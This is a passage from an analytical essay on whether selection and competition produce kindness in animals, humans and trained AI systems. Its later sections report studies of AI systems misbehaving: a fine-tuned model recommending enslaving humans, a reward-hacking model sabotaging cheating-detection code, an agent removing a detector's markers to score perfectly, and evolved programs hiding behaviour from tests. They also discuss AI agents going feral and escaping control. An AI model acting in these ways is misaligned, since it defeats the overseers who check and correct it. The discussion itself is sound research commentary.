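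A commenter on the talk thought locusts a smaller danger than Carlsmith does, because targets in space are far apart and whoever reaches one first can probably defend it easily. He gave this about an 80% chance and estimated that leaving locusts alone would lose about 20% of the future's value. But easy defence would also protect locusts that arrived first. If they set out from the same place as everyone else at close to the speed of light and travelled 1% faster, they would reach a galaxy a billion light years away about ten million years before the others. Nobody knows enough about such journeys to put much weight on the commenter's estimates or on this calculation.

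### More familiar handicaps

Locusts are an extreme case, and Carlsmith admits that choosing the values best suited to beating ours, out of all possible values, is a bit of a cheat. Some of his other examples are closer to ordinary life. Good people may refuse to lie or steal. They may have to protect those who can't protect themselves, and while they stop to ask whether a plan is cruel, someone else may carry it out.

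After Britain freed the enslaved workers in its Caribbean colonies in the 1830s, tariffs protected the colonies' sugar from cheaper sugar that enslaved people grew in Cuba and Brazil. Parliament phased out this protection after 1846. British shoppers bought more slave-grown sugar, and many Caribbean estates failed. The planters couldn't copy their competitors without restoring slavery. Slavery ended in Cuba in 1886 and in Brazil in 1888 after wars, revolts, escapes and political campaigns, not simply because free labour produced cheaper sugar.

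Kind people also have advantages, because others trust them more readily and so choose them as partners more often. Whether kindness is a handicap overall depends on whom people compete with and what they compete over. A reputation for honesty helps a shopkeeper who depends on regular customers, but a hen farmer doesn't benefit from giving his birds more room if shoppers compare only prices.

### Whether selection favours patience

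In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), Christiano argues that selection among far-sighted agents needn't favour selfishness. If a rival were trying to take over the universe, someone who wanted it to be full of happy people would gather resources too, or join with others to stop him, rather than spend everything on making people happy today. Egoists and altruists would therefore behave alike for a long time, and those willing to wait would gain on those who weren't.

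Suppose an impatient family spends enough that its fortune grows by 1% a year, while a patient family with the same investments spends less and its fortune grows by 4%. If the patient family starts with 1% of their combined wealth, it will have half after about 157 years. Christiano expects patient people to gain political influence and population share in a similar way, so that the most influential values in a thousand years would be those of people who had cared about that distant future.

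He gives two reasons why history doesn't look like this. First, animals don't work backwards from distant goals. A squirrel doesn't bury nuts to provide for its great-grandchildren, and even people mostly pursue aims they can reach within their lives. Selection among such creatures favours those that want food, mates and status for their own sake. Second, humans can't copy their values. A child gets half her genes from each parent, grows up among other people and forms her own opinions. Foundations have a similar problem because they have to hire from whatever population exists at the time.

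Benjamin Franklin tested both conditions in his will, which took effect when he died in 1790. He left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to be lent at interest to young married tradesmen who had served apprenticeships. The last of the money would become available only after 200 years. By 1990 Boston's fund held about $4.5 million and Philadelphia's about $2 million. Franklin's patience increased his influence, but apprenticeship had declined, the trustees had found other uses for the money, and the funds had grown much more slowly than he hoped.

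Christiano thinks that future minds could plan better and pass on their values exactly. Better planning is easier to believe in than exact transmission of values. Software is easy to copy, but a mind that learns for a thousand years may change what it wants, as people do. An agent that cares about this has to spend effort checking its successors and may hesitate to send them far away, so an agent that doesn't care can expand faster. Britain's American colonies broke away and became more powerful than Britain, so a parent can have very successful descendants without keeping them loyal. If careless expansion has even a small advantage at each step, selection will favour agents that tolerate some change in their values.

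Waiting may also change an altruist's values. Carlsmith worries that agents who gather power as a means will come to want it for its own sake, which would gradually turn altruists into something like locusts. And an altruist who only invests doesn't help anyone who suffers in the meantime.

Even with perfect planning and perfect copying, an agent can be patient without being kind. In *The Future of Darwinism*, Brian Tomasik (2013) accepts that far-sighted altruists might compete successfully, but he points out that an egoist who expects to live for billions of years, or who cares about his descendants, has just as much reason to think ahead. He also doubts that planning for a million years from now gives anyone much advantage over corporations and rich people who plan shrewdly for the next few decades.

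Christiano's answer depends on what people want apart from their wishes for themselves in the near future. He thinks their hopes for the distant future are fairly generous and sensitive to fairness, and would become more so with reflection. He expects a world built on humanity's combined long-term wishes to be perhaps ten times worse by his own standards than one built on his values, but probably not a thousand times worse. He admits that his impressions come mostly from academics and intellectuals. People may be generous about the distant future partly because it requires no sacrifice from them today.

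Tomasik guesses that powerful people in the far future will resemble today's, with a few real altruists among many who mostly serve themselves. He expects powerful agents to keep returning one another's favours because doing so benefits them, but he is less sure that compassion will last for animals and others who have nothing to offer.

### Whether competition would produce similar values again

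In a December 2025 talk, the AI researcher Beren Millidge considered what might happen if no single AI system took over and a great many had to compete. He argued that pessimists, who expect harsh competition to destroy everything but the drive to reproduce, overlook where human values came from. Our ancestors lived under such competition, and it produced a species that values friendship, play and justice.

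He starts with plankton, which compete fiercely for light and nutrients in water that is much the same everywhere. Yet the sea contains thousands of plankton species instead of a single perfect one. An organism that spends energy on growing fast can't also spend it on defence. And when a species becomes very common, others gain by specialising in eating or infecting it. Cheats in Frank's model are limited in the same way, since they do well only while rare.

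Cooperation has evolved many times because groups can do what individuals can't. Millidge thinks affection and friendship hold such groups together, while anger and envy lead people to punish cheats and resist anyone who becomes too powerful. Cultures then turned these drives into ideas such as duty, charity and justice. He doubts such values arise when competition weakens, because a population without selection mostly drifts at random.

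Theories of kinship, reciprocity and partner choice support much of this history. But a process that produced kindness once may not do so again, and Millidge lists the conditions he thinks kindness needed to evolve.

| Condition | Why it mattered | Whether it would hold among competing AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Coalitions could restrain a bully | Perhaps among the AI systems, but probably not between them and humans |
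| Gains from cooperation | Both sides could profit | Often, though less if each wants only one thing |
| Repeated dealings, memory and reputation | Cheating had later consequences | Probably better than among humans |
| Good communication | People could make plans and settle disputes | Probably better than among humans |
| A need to prevent cheating | People developed loyalty, guilt and anger | Less, if they can read one another's minds |
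| Limited computation | People followed rules such as "do not steal" instead of recalculating each time | Less, if thinking becomes cheap |

The conditions that support cooperation are the most likely to hold. Repeated dealings make helping worthwhile in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and agents that never forgot a betrayal would have even more reason to keep their promises. The conditions that made people care about each other and kept the strong from ignoring the weak may not hold.

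Millidge seems partly wrong to suggest that very capable agents might calculate exactly when to betray someone and so have no use for values. In the envelope game, the helper does better by not looking inside the envelope if her partner would leave her for looking, even though looking takes no effort. Making calculation easier doesn't remove this advantage, which depends on whether others can tell that she isn't calculating. Agents that could read one another's minds could tell easily. But they might also find it easy to write contracts that made trust unnecessary, so mind-reading could favour either sincere concern or none.

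A commenter on the talk also objected that useful cooperation isn't friendship. As a child he had a rule of asking his parents to drive him places, and dropped it as soon as it stopped being useful. He argued that agents that cooperate because it benefits them will likewise betray their allies when it no longer does. Another commenter compared such agents to corporations, which have reputations and keep agreements, although a world of only corporations would be dead. A third thought evolution could have made social animals with instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's.

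### How humans treat weaker species

People are the most cooperative of the great apes, and their cooperation has been terrible for many other animals. In 1741 shipwrecked sailors in the North Pacific found Steller's sea cow, a slow, gentle relative of the manatee that grew to about eight metres long. The naturalist Georg Steller described the animals gathering round a wounded companion and trying to free it. Hunters worked together in boats to harpoon them, and the species was extinct by about 1768. The sailors dealt with one another repeatedly, knew one another's reputations and communicated well, but none of this gave them a reason to spare the sea cows.

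In the comments on his talk, Millidge agreed that competition doesn't always produce goodness and that future cooperation need not include humans. One reader responded that competition seems to have produced goodness among humans of similar power, but that how humans treat other species is a discouraging sign of what AI might do. If AI systems become far stronger than people, the theory that explains why humans are kind to friends gives little reason to expect AI systems to be kind to people.

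Concern for powerless creatures can affect what powerful ones do, especially when helping them requires little sacrifice. Whales had no way to bargain or retaliate, but in 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling, and several species have since recovered strongly. By the time of the vote, most countries had cheaper substitutes for whale oil, and Japan and Norway, where people still ate whale meat, objected. Hens have received less protection because people eat far more eggs than whale meat.

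### Hanson on good and evil

Robin Hanson gives a less flattering history of how competition shaped people. He uses "good" to mean following and enforcing a group's norms, and "evil" to mean competing in ways those norms forbid. Early norms required sharing and forbade hitting, boasting and forming factions. In his account, selection then most strongly favoured people who appeared to obey while secretly conspiring with allies, and this is mostly how foragers became cleverer. War later drove the evolution of farming societies, and capitalism has driven change in industrial ones. Each time, moral rules changed to support the stronger force, as when religions came to bless wars.

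Hanson would rather let capitalism run most things than restrain it. He thinks that since about 1900 nations, and later activists, have let culture drift towards habits that won't last. Among other things, he suggests that investors pay parents to raise profitable children. He thinks norms would survive in such a world and would still prevent some of the damage competition does.

Hanson's account of hypocrisy agrees with some of the evidence, including Batson's students, who tossed a coin and then kept the pleasant task anyway. But his definitions make "evil" look stronger than it is. If breaking norms counts as evil and competition rewards whatever works, most change will be attributed to evil. One reader asked why psychopaths are so rare if evil is more adaptive. Hanson could answer that he means ordinary schemers, who care about their allies, but that would concede that schemers need loyalty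 and affection within their faction. In Choi and Bowles's simulations, war favoured generosity towards one's own group, so even brutal competition may produce some of what we value.

Hanson mentions the Amish as a group that might inherit the future. Their population in North America doubles about every 20 years, mainly because they have large families and most of their children stay Amish. They are also pacifists and help rebuild one another's barns. Present-day selection between cultures seems to favour fertility and loyalty more than ruthlessness. But the Amish can be pacifists because they live in countries with police and armies.

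### Limiting competition

If some competitors would always beat kinder ones, kind people can survive only by preventing such competition. Bostrom proposes a "singleton", a single decision-maker at the highest level, such as a world government, with enough power to change which types of agents succeed. Alexander wanted a "Gardener" to protect human values across the universe, though he recognised that perfect coordination under one authority risks producing another Stalin.

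Carlsmith also thinks that the best futures would need considerable limits on competition, at least from locusts, but the prospect frightens him. He compares it to the myth of Cronus, who swallowed his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him. Compounding encourages this fear, because everyone else can easily stop locusts that hold 1% of resources, but after 460 steps the locusts hold as much as everyone else. The best time to stop them is therefore before the danger is obvious, which is also when it is easiest to mistake a harmless newcomer for a locust.

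Tokugawa Japan shows both the benefits and the risks of such a bargain. After more than a century of civil war, its rulers kept the peace for about 250 years from the early seventeenth century by holding lords' families hostage, restricting guns and foreign trade, and forbidding most Japanese people to leave the country. They also censored books and persecuted Christians. When American warships arrived in 1853, Japan had no navy that could turn them away. A civilisation that had given up competing could be just as vulnerable to aliens who hadn't, though Carlsmith suspects there may be none near enough to matter.

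Central control doesn't end competition either, since officials still compete for promotion. Stalin rose by outmanoeuvring rivals inside a party that had already abolished competing parties. An office with power over everyone's future is likely to attract the people best at winning power. As Tomasik argues, a ruler who ended competition altogether could still create a great deal of suffering, for example by running detailed simulations of animal life.

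A coalition could also set limits on competition. Millidge hopes that many AI systems with decent, overlapping values would band together against a dangerous one, much as Boehm thinks foragers joined forces against bullies. Such a coalition could forbid a few things, such as building locusts or creating minds to suffer, and let its members compete over the rest. This seems better than relying on a single Gardener, partly because a coalition would be harder for one tyrant to capture. But it works only if enough members care about those it is meant to protect. Foragers restrained bullies because they were the victims themselves, whereas a coalition that protected hens would need members willing to pay more for eggs.

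## What human evolution implies for trained AI systems

A coalition that protects the weak needs members who care about them, and some of its members may one day be AI systems. Developers train these systems, so they don't have to wait for them to evolve. A language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, is a network with billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, a program gives the model passages of human writing, measures how badly it predicts each next word and changes the numbers slightly to reduce the error. In later stages, the program strengthens whatever led to answers that people rated highly or to solutions that passed an automatic check. Training is therefore an optimisation process, like natural selection, and involves no concern for anyone.

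### The argument from existence

Natural selection is a mindless process that produced kind people, so training might produce kind machines. This argument is sound if it claims only that kind machines are possible. To show that they are likely, we would have to show that training resembles human evolution in several ways. Training would have to reward behaviour that concern for others helps produce, and concern would have to be an easier way for the learner to get the reward than calculation or pretence. The concern would also have to extend to people, not just to other AI systems, and last once the system became much more capable than it was in training.

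In some respects training looks like a more promising way to produce kindness than evolution. Natural selection responds only to how many descendants a creature leaves, while training can correct a model word by word. Many developers also want their models to be kind, whereas nobody was trying to make early humans kind. However, developers can reward only what they observe, and a system that cares about people may behave just like one that has only learned what its trainers like.

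Pessimists point out that selection favoured reproduction for billions of years without producing people who try to maximise it. If developers select for kindness as evolution selected for reproduction, models may end up with a goal that merely accompanied kindness in training. So although human evolution suggests that indifferent processes can produce kindness, it also gives reason to doubt that they produce what they select for.

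People also disagree about whether to compare training with human evolution or with a single person's life. Selection shaped the genome, which has about three billion letters, or about 750 megabytes at two bits a letter. That is far too little to specify the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections one by one, so each person's values develop partly through learning. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner built on this idea in 2022 with shard theory, which holds that rewards during a person's life build up many separate drives, or "shards", each active in certain situations. They argue that training resembles childhood more than evolution, and that researchers should ask how children come to care about others.

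### Soares's case against kindness by default

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022) that training is unlikely to make AI systems kind in the way people are. He gave four reasons, and several readers sympathetic to shard theory replied.

Soares's first reason is that AI systems could get the benefits human ancestors got from kindness in other ways. If kindness helped those ancestors win allies, an AI system could win allies through a long record of honesty or by letting others inspect its reasoning. Two systems could also merge and pursue a single set of aims. The readers mostly agreed that it would be hopeless to put AI systems in a simulated Stone Age and wait for them to become kind. But they thought this was unnecessary, since the Wright brothers learned about flight by studying birds and didn't have to evolve new ones. This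 is a good answer to anyone who thinks kindness is impossible to build, but the readers still concede Soares's main point that kindness won't appear just because cooperation is useful.

He also thinks human kindness is full of details that could have been different, including how far people adopt one another's aims, how long their patience lasts, which kinds of cheating anger them and what sort of power corrupts them. An AI system might have something like kindness but fill in these details differently, and then turn on its allies in circumstances nobody thought to test. One reader replied that researchers don't need to repeat the history behind these details, because they can study all its effects in living human minds. The reader also wouldn't want to copy everyday human kindness exactly, and was more worried about getting a system to care about others for their own sake at all.

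Another reader proposed a simpler target: an AI system could try to keep people able to pursue their goals without needing to know what those goals are. He pointed out that human altruism extends to animals, so it can't depend on sharing all of their values. A critic objected that the easiest way to make people more capable might be to change them so much that they no longer wanted the same things. The proposer answered that it would be easier for a powerful system to improve itself and act on people's behalf than to change them. The critic partly accepted this. But the proposal would be dangerous if the system gave people more options while ignoring what they would choose, as a parent might send a child to the best school when she wants to stay with her friends.

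Soares's third reason concerns empathy. He suggests that people may imagine others' feelings with the same machinery that produces their own, so picturing someone's pain is somewhat painful. An AI system with a different design might predict people's pain accurately without minding it. Psychopaths who charm their victims show that even humans can read others well without caring about them. The reader replied that if kindness depends on a feature like this, engineers should make it a design requirement. He also expected training to produce the same shortcut, since using one model for oneself and others saves effort. That seems less likely for a system whose workings are so unlike a person's, and nobody yet knows which features of the brain engineers would have to copy.

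Finally, Soares worries that reflection could change an AI system's values. Suppose a system is kind only when it can see a person's face. When it notices that it ignores people it can't see, it could become consistent by caring about everyone or by caring about no one. He thinks small differences in how a system settles such conflicts could lead to very different values. The reader answered that a system that already valued altruism, and approved of valuing it, would avoid conclusions that it expected to destroy its altruism. Soares agreed that the danger is greater before the system approves of its own altruism.

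Soares makes a strong case that developers shouldn't count on kindness appearing by itself. His case against deliberately trying to produce it is weaker, because listing the ways such attempts could fail doesn't show how often they would.

### How reliably people become kind

Some of the optimists argue that human learning is quite good at producing kindness. Blind children can't see the smiles that might reward a sighted baby for paying attention to people, but they don't seem to grow up caring less about others. Kindness can apparently develop even when a child's experience is very different, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to produce it in a different kind of learner, such as an AI system.

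One proposal tries to measure, in bits of selection, how far ordinary human learning is from producing people kind enough to trust with great power. Each bit halves the number of candidates, so if one person in *n* is kind enough, choosing that person takes log₂ *n* bits. That is about 10 bits for one in a thousand and about 30 for one in a billion. Training can apply far more selection than that, so a process like human learning might need only a modest amount of extra selection.

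The calculation works only if someone can recognise the kindest person. An employer who interviewed a thousand applicants and picked the one who seemed kindest might well hire the best actor. Critics also pointed out that people are mostly kind to those of similar power, and that very few are vegan. Perhaps one person in a billion would never abuse a weaker species, or perhaps nobody can say, since so few people have held that much power unchecked. The optimists' argument is more useful as a reason to study how children become kind than as an estimate of how hard it is to make a machine kind.

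### Learning from human writing

Soares's essay appeared weeks before ChatGPT, and the systems that followed are less alien than some of his examples suggest. A model that learns from human writing has to predict what a grieving widow says to her sister and how a generous man explains a gift. It can learn about human values from the millions of books and conversations in which people have described them, instead of having to rediscover them from rewards. This may help with the worry that an AI system would fill in the details of kindness differently than people do.

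But people also write threats, scams and defences of massacre. Before any further training, a language model can continue a text by a saint or a torturer, depending on how the text begins. Later training makes one character, usually a helpful and polite one, much more likely to appear. A model can know what a kind person would say without caring about anyone, and it may learn to play a kind character in ordinary conversations without having any settled concern that would guide it in other situations.

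Paul Christiano has suggested that even a badly trained AI system might keep a little kindness, and that a little could be enough for people to survive. Humanity would probably devote more than a millionth of its resources to protecting the wishes of weaker beings. Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a system that controlled all the Sun's output and used a millionth of it for people could give them more than 2,000 times as much energy as Earth gets now.

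The comparison with humans also suggests a risk that a small wish to help others will be outweighed by a larger wish to use what they need. People spend money on animal welfare, but they spend far more on meat and eggs. Christiano's argument works best if leaving people alone would interfere with very few of an AI's other goals, as leaving whales alone interfered with little else for most countries.

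### Experiments on narrow training

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues tested whether teaching a model one bad habit changes how it behaves in general. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and receives code with a hidden security flaw. None of the examples discussed ethics or AI. The researchers then asked the model eight unrelated questions, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. It gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including some that recommended enslaving humans, while the original model gave no such answers.

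The researchers trained another copy on the same flawed code, but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. This copy showed no such change. Because the code was the same, writing flawed code cannot by itself explain the difference. The first model seems to have learned something about the sort of assistant that would secretly harm a user.

A team at Anthropic led by Monte MacDiarmid reported a more realistic case in November 2025. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then rewarded it for solving tasks from Anthropic's own training where such cheating was possible. Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was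 acceptable in this setting reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75–90%, although it still cheated almost every time it could.

Both experiments suggest that training can change more than a habit. If a man who starts falsifying his expenses also begins lying to his friends and sabotaging the auditors, we suspect that his character has changed. Telling the model that cheating is allowed seems to work because someone who cheats with permission need not be dishonest. This supports the idea that what a model learns from an action depends partly on what the action implies about whoever does it. It may also offer some hope for kindness, since training on examples of good conduct could lead to good conduct in new situations, but neither experiment tested that.

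It is harder to say that these models acquired values. Betley and colleagues trained another copy to write flawed code only when a certain marker appeared in the request. That copy gave hostile answers about half the time with the marker and almost never without it. MacDiarmid's team found that standard safety training made their model behave well in ordinary conversation, but the model still misbehaved when working as an agent on longer tasks. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI found that about 120 good examples were enough to stop a model trained on flawed code from giving hostile answers. A person's values can depend on the situation too, but we would hesitate to say that someone valued cruelty if he gave it up after a few minutes of practice at something else. A model learns characters from human writing, and perhaps such training mostly changes which one it plays.

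Batson could separate concern from self-interest by giving people an easy way to stop watching someone suffer without helping. A comparable test for AI would have to let a model get high ratings without helping anyone, and the model must not detect that it is being tested. If it still helped, that would be better evidence of concern than kind answers to direct questions, however many it gave.

### Hendrycks on selection among AI systems

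Even if some developers train kind systems, others may train unkind ones that spread faster. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that this is likely. In his view, AI systems meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection (variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction), because companies build many versions, base new ones on old ones and abandon those that do badly. A new generation of AI systems also doesn't take decades to produce, as a human generation does.

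Hendrycks imagines companies giving AI agents open-ended jobs, such as finding new ways to make money, within set limits. One company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, so it will tend to earn more, and rivals will copy it. Companies that check every decision will lose to those that don't. He expects the surviving agents to deceive people, seek power and make themselves hard to switch off.

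He then considers whether the usual causes of cooperation could prevent this. AI systems might return one another's favours, but people would eventually have nothing to offer them, just as ravens have little to offer us. Kin selection would favour AI systems that help similar systems, not humans. He has more hope for incentives, for something like a conscience, and for coalitions against exploiters, which resemble those of Boehm's foragers.

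The three conditions alone don't establish his conclusion that the winners will be selfish, because selection favours whichever agents do better under the rules people enforce. Suppose companies copy agents in proportion to their earnings, and agents that break the law earn 20% more. If inspectors catch and delete 10% of the lawbreakers in each round, a lawbreaking agent leaves 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 copies for every copy an honest one leaves. Starting from 1% of all agents, lawbreakers would make up half after about 60 rounds. But if inspectors catch 20%, the ratio falls to 0.96 and lawbreakers die out.

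Hendrycks also uses "selfish" very broadly. He says an AI system that takes over someone's job is often behaving selfishly, whatever its intentions. This use of the word would also cover a combine harvester that replaces farm workers. His warnings about deception and loss of control are more serious, but they need more support than the fact that AI systems spread at different rates.

### Domesticated AI

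In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. Lewontin's conditions (variation, inheritance and different rates of reproduction) cover any selection, including a breeder's. The expectation of selfishness comes from blind selection, which nobody directs. Their example is dogs, which meet Lewontin's conditions, yet many breeds are gentle because people didn't let vicious dogs breed. They consider an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction and feral if it has escaped that control. By this test, today's AI systems are domesticated, because people decide which to develop, release and withdraw.

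They add that AI development also differs from ordinary biological evolution because companies borrow ideas from rivals, which tangles lines of descent, and engineers can replace a whole design instead of changing it slightly. If designers can foresee some of the effects of their choices, they can steer away from traits they don't want.

Boudry and Friederich respond to the worry about market pressure by pointing to aviation. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid dangerous airlines and governments regulate them. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie, evidence of poor security contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. However, passengers insist on safety because they are on the plane, whereas someone who buys an AI agent to outwit other people's customers may not care what happens to those customers.

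The two philosophers don't claim that domesticated AI systems are necessarily safe. An army could breed deadly ones and keep complete control of their reproduction. Breeders can also get something they never wanted. The Lenape potato was developed for making crisps, but American growers had to give it up in 1970 because it contained too much of a natural toxin. In 1996 the geneticist William Muir reported an experiment in which he selected hens by the performance of whole cages instead of individual birds, since a hen can do well by bullying her cagemates. Annual deaths in the cages fell from 68% to about 9% between the second and third generations. People control which hens breed under either method, but only selection by cage takes account of what the hens do to one another. Developers who judge AI agents one at a time by how many tasks they complete could make the same mistake as breeders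 who count only each hen's eggs.

One argument is that clever systems might hide unwanted traits from their developers. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would already have to be selfish to do this, so the argument is circular. They have seen no good reason to expect selfishness to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it.

This reply is too quick, because the variation that selection needs can come from any source, and experiments such as MacDiarmid's show that training can accidentally produce a tendency to sabotage. Deception doesn't require selfish intentions either. Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues (2020) collected stories from researchers who evolve computer programs, including one from Charles Ofria, who wanted to stop his programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant separately and deleted any that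 copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to detect the test and stop copying while it ran, without any awareness of being tested. The same would happen in the example of the lawbreaking agents if some variants were harder to catch, because inspections would remove the ones that were easier to catch.

### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned in *Evolvable AI*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in April 2026, that AI systems may soon be able to evolve in their own right. They distinguish breeder selection, in which people set the criteria and control copying, from ecosystem selection, which arises in open environments without that control. Boudry and Friederich draw almost the same distinction, but Müller and colleagues think ecosystem selection is much closer.

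Their examples include Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray started in 1990 with a single self-copying program 80 instructions long. Its descendants competed for memory and processing time, and Ray did not specify what they should evolve. Parasites only 45 instructions long soon appeared and copied themselves by using their neighbours' code. More recently, researchers built the Darwin Gödel Machine, which uses a language model to rewrite the code of its own programming agents and keeps the useful new versions. Over many rounds, it raised their score on a standard set of software repair tasks from 20% to 50%.

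Boudry replied in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that the Darwin Gödel Machine is still a case of breeding, because people chose the tests that decide which agents have descendants. He is right, but in one case control over the test did not give the system's developers what they wanted. They reported that when they tried to reduce false claims about using tools, one version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the detector relied on.

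Müller and colleagues object to the comparison with domestication mainly because farmers select animals for traits such as milk and wool, which have little effect on whether people can control them. Developers, they argue, select AI systems for intelligence, which does affect control. Boudry answers that chess programs have been far better than any grandmaster for years and are no harder to control. But a chess program has no information about the people who run it, and Boudry and Friederich themselves expect developers to build systems that understand their own situation, because such systems are more useful. Intelligence need not make a system want to escape, but it would make escape easier for any system that did.

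They also disagree about freely available models, which anyone can copy and modify. Müller and colleagues liken thousands of users selecting for different things to an ecosystem. Boudry compares it to medieval farming, where many people bred crops and dogs without a central plan and got many different varieties instead of a single dangerous one. If some users breed AI systems for fraud, he would blame the users and not blind evolution. That description is fair, but knowing that a person chose the trait does little to help a victim of fraud. Selection by many users can also favour a trait that none of them chose. For example, people may keep using the systems that keep them talking.

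The two sides largely agree about what would happen if AI systems began copying themselves without human control. Müller and colleagues point out that imperfect attempts to remove them would favour those hardest to remove, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this and thinks some systems will probably go feral eventually, but he expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. He notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. But a skin fungus that people spread around the world has probably driven dozens of amphibian species to extinction, partly because it can also live on many other species. Feral AI systems would at first depend on power stations and chip factories that people run, which would give people an advantage while that dependence lasted.

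Others have tried to define the boundary between breeding and blind selection more precisely. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) assumes that people decide which systems get computing resources, and so which lineages grow, while the systems determine how their descendants will differ from them. A breeder in that position can reject the variants she is offered but can't choose the next ones. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems designing their own successors would plan ahead, so their evolution would not be blind. But they would plan by their own criteria, and if many such systems competed, those most inclined to produce successors would tend to become more common, even if none of them had planned it.

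When Boudry sent the journal a shorter version of his criticism, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, appealed to the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty about a serious and irreversible danger does not justify delaying cost-effective protection. This doesn't fully settle the dispute, because people who disagree about the danger will also disagree about which protections are cost-effective. Boudry already agrees that self-copying agents should probably be illegal, and a ban would take little away from most users of AI. The disagreement matters more for measures that would take more away, such as restricting models that anyone can modify.

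Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add that regulators can't act on the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until they can measure it. They propose assessing how far a whole system of agents can evolve, as well as how capable or deceptive a model is. Assessors might check whether agents can start new copies without permission, whether the copies inherit changes, and who decides which ones keep running. They would also need to check whether agents behave differently during the assessment, as Ofria's programs did.
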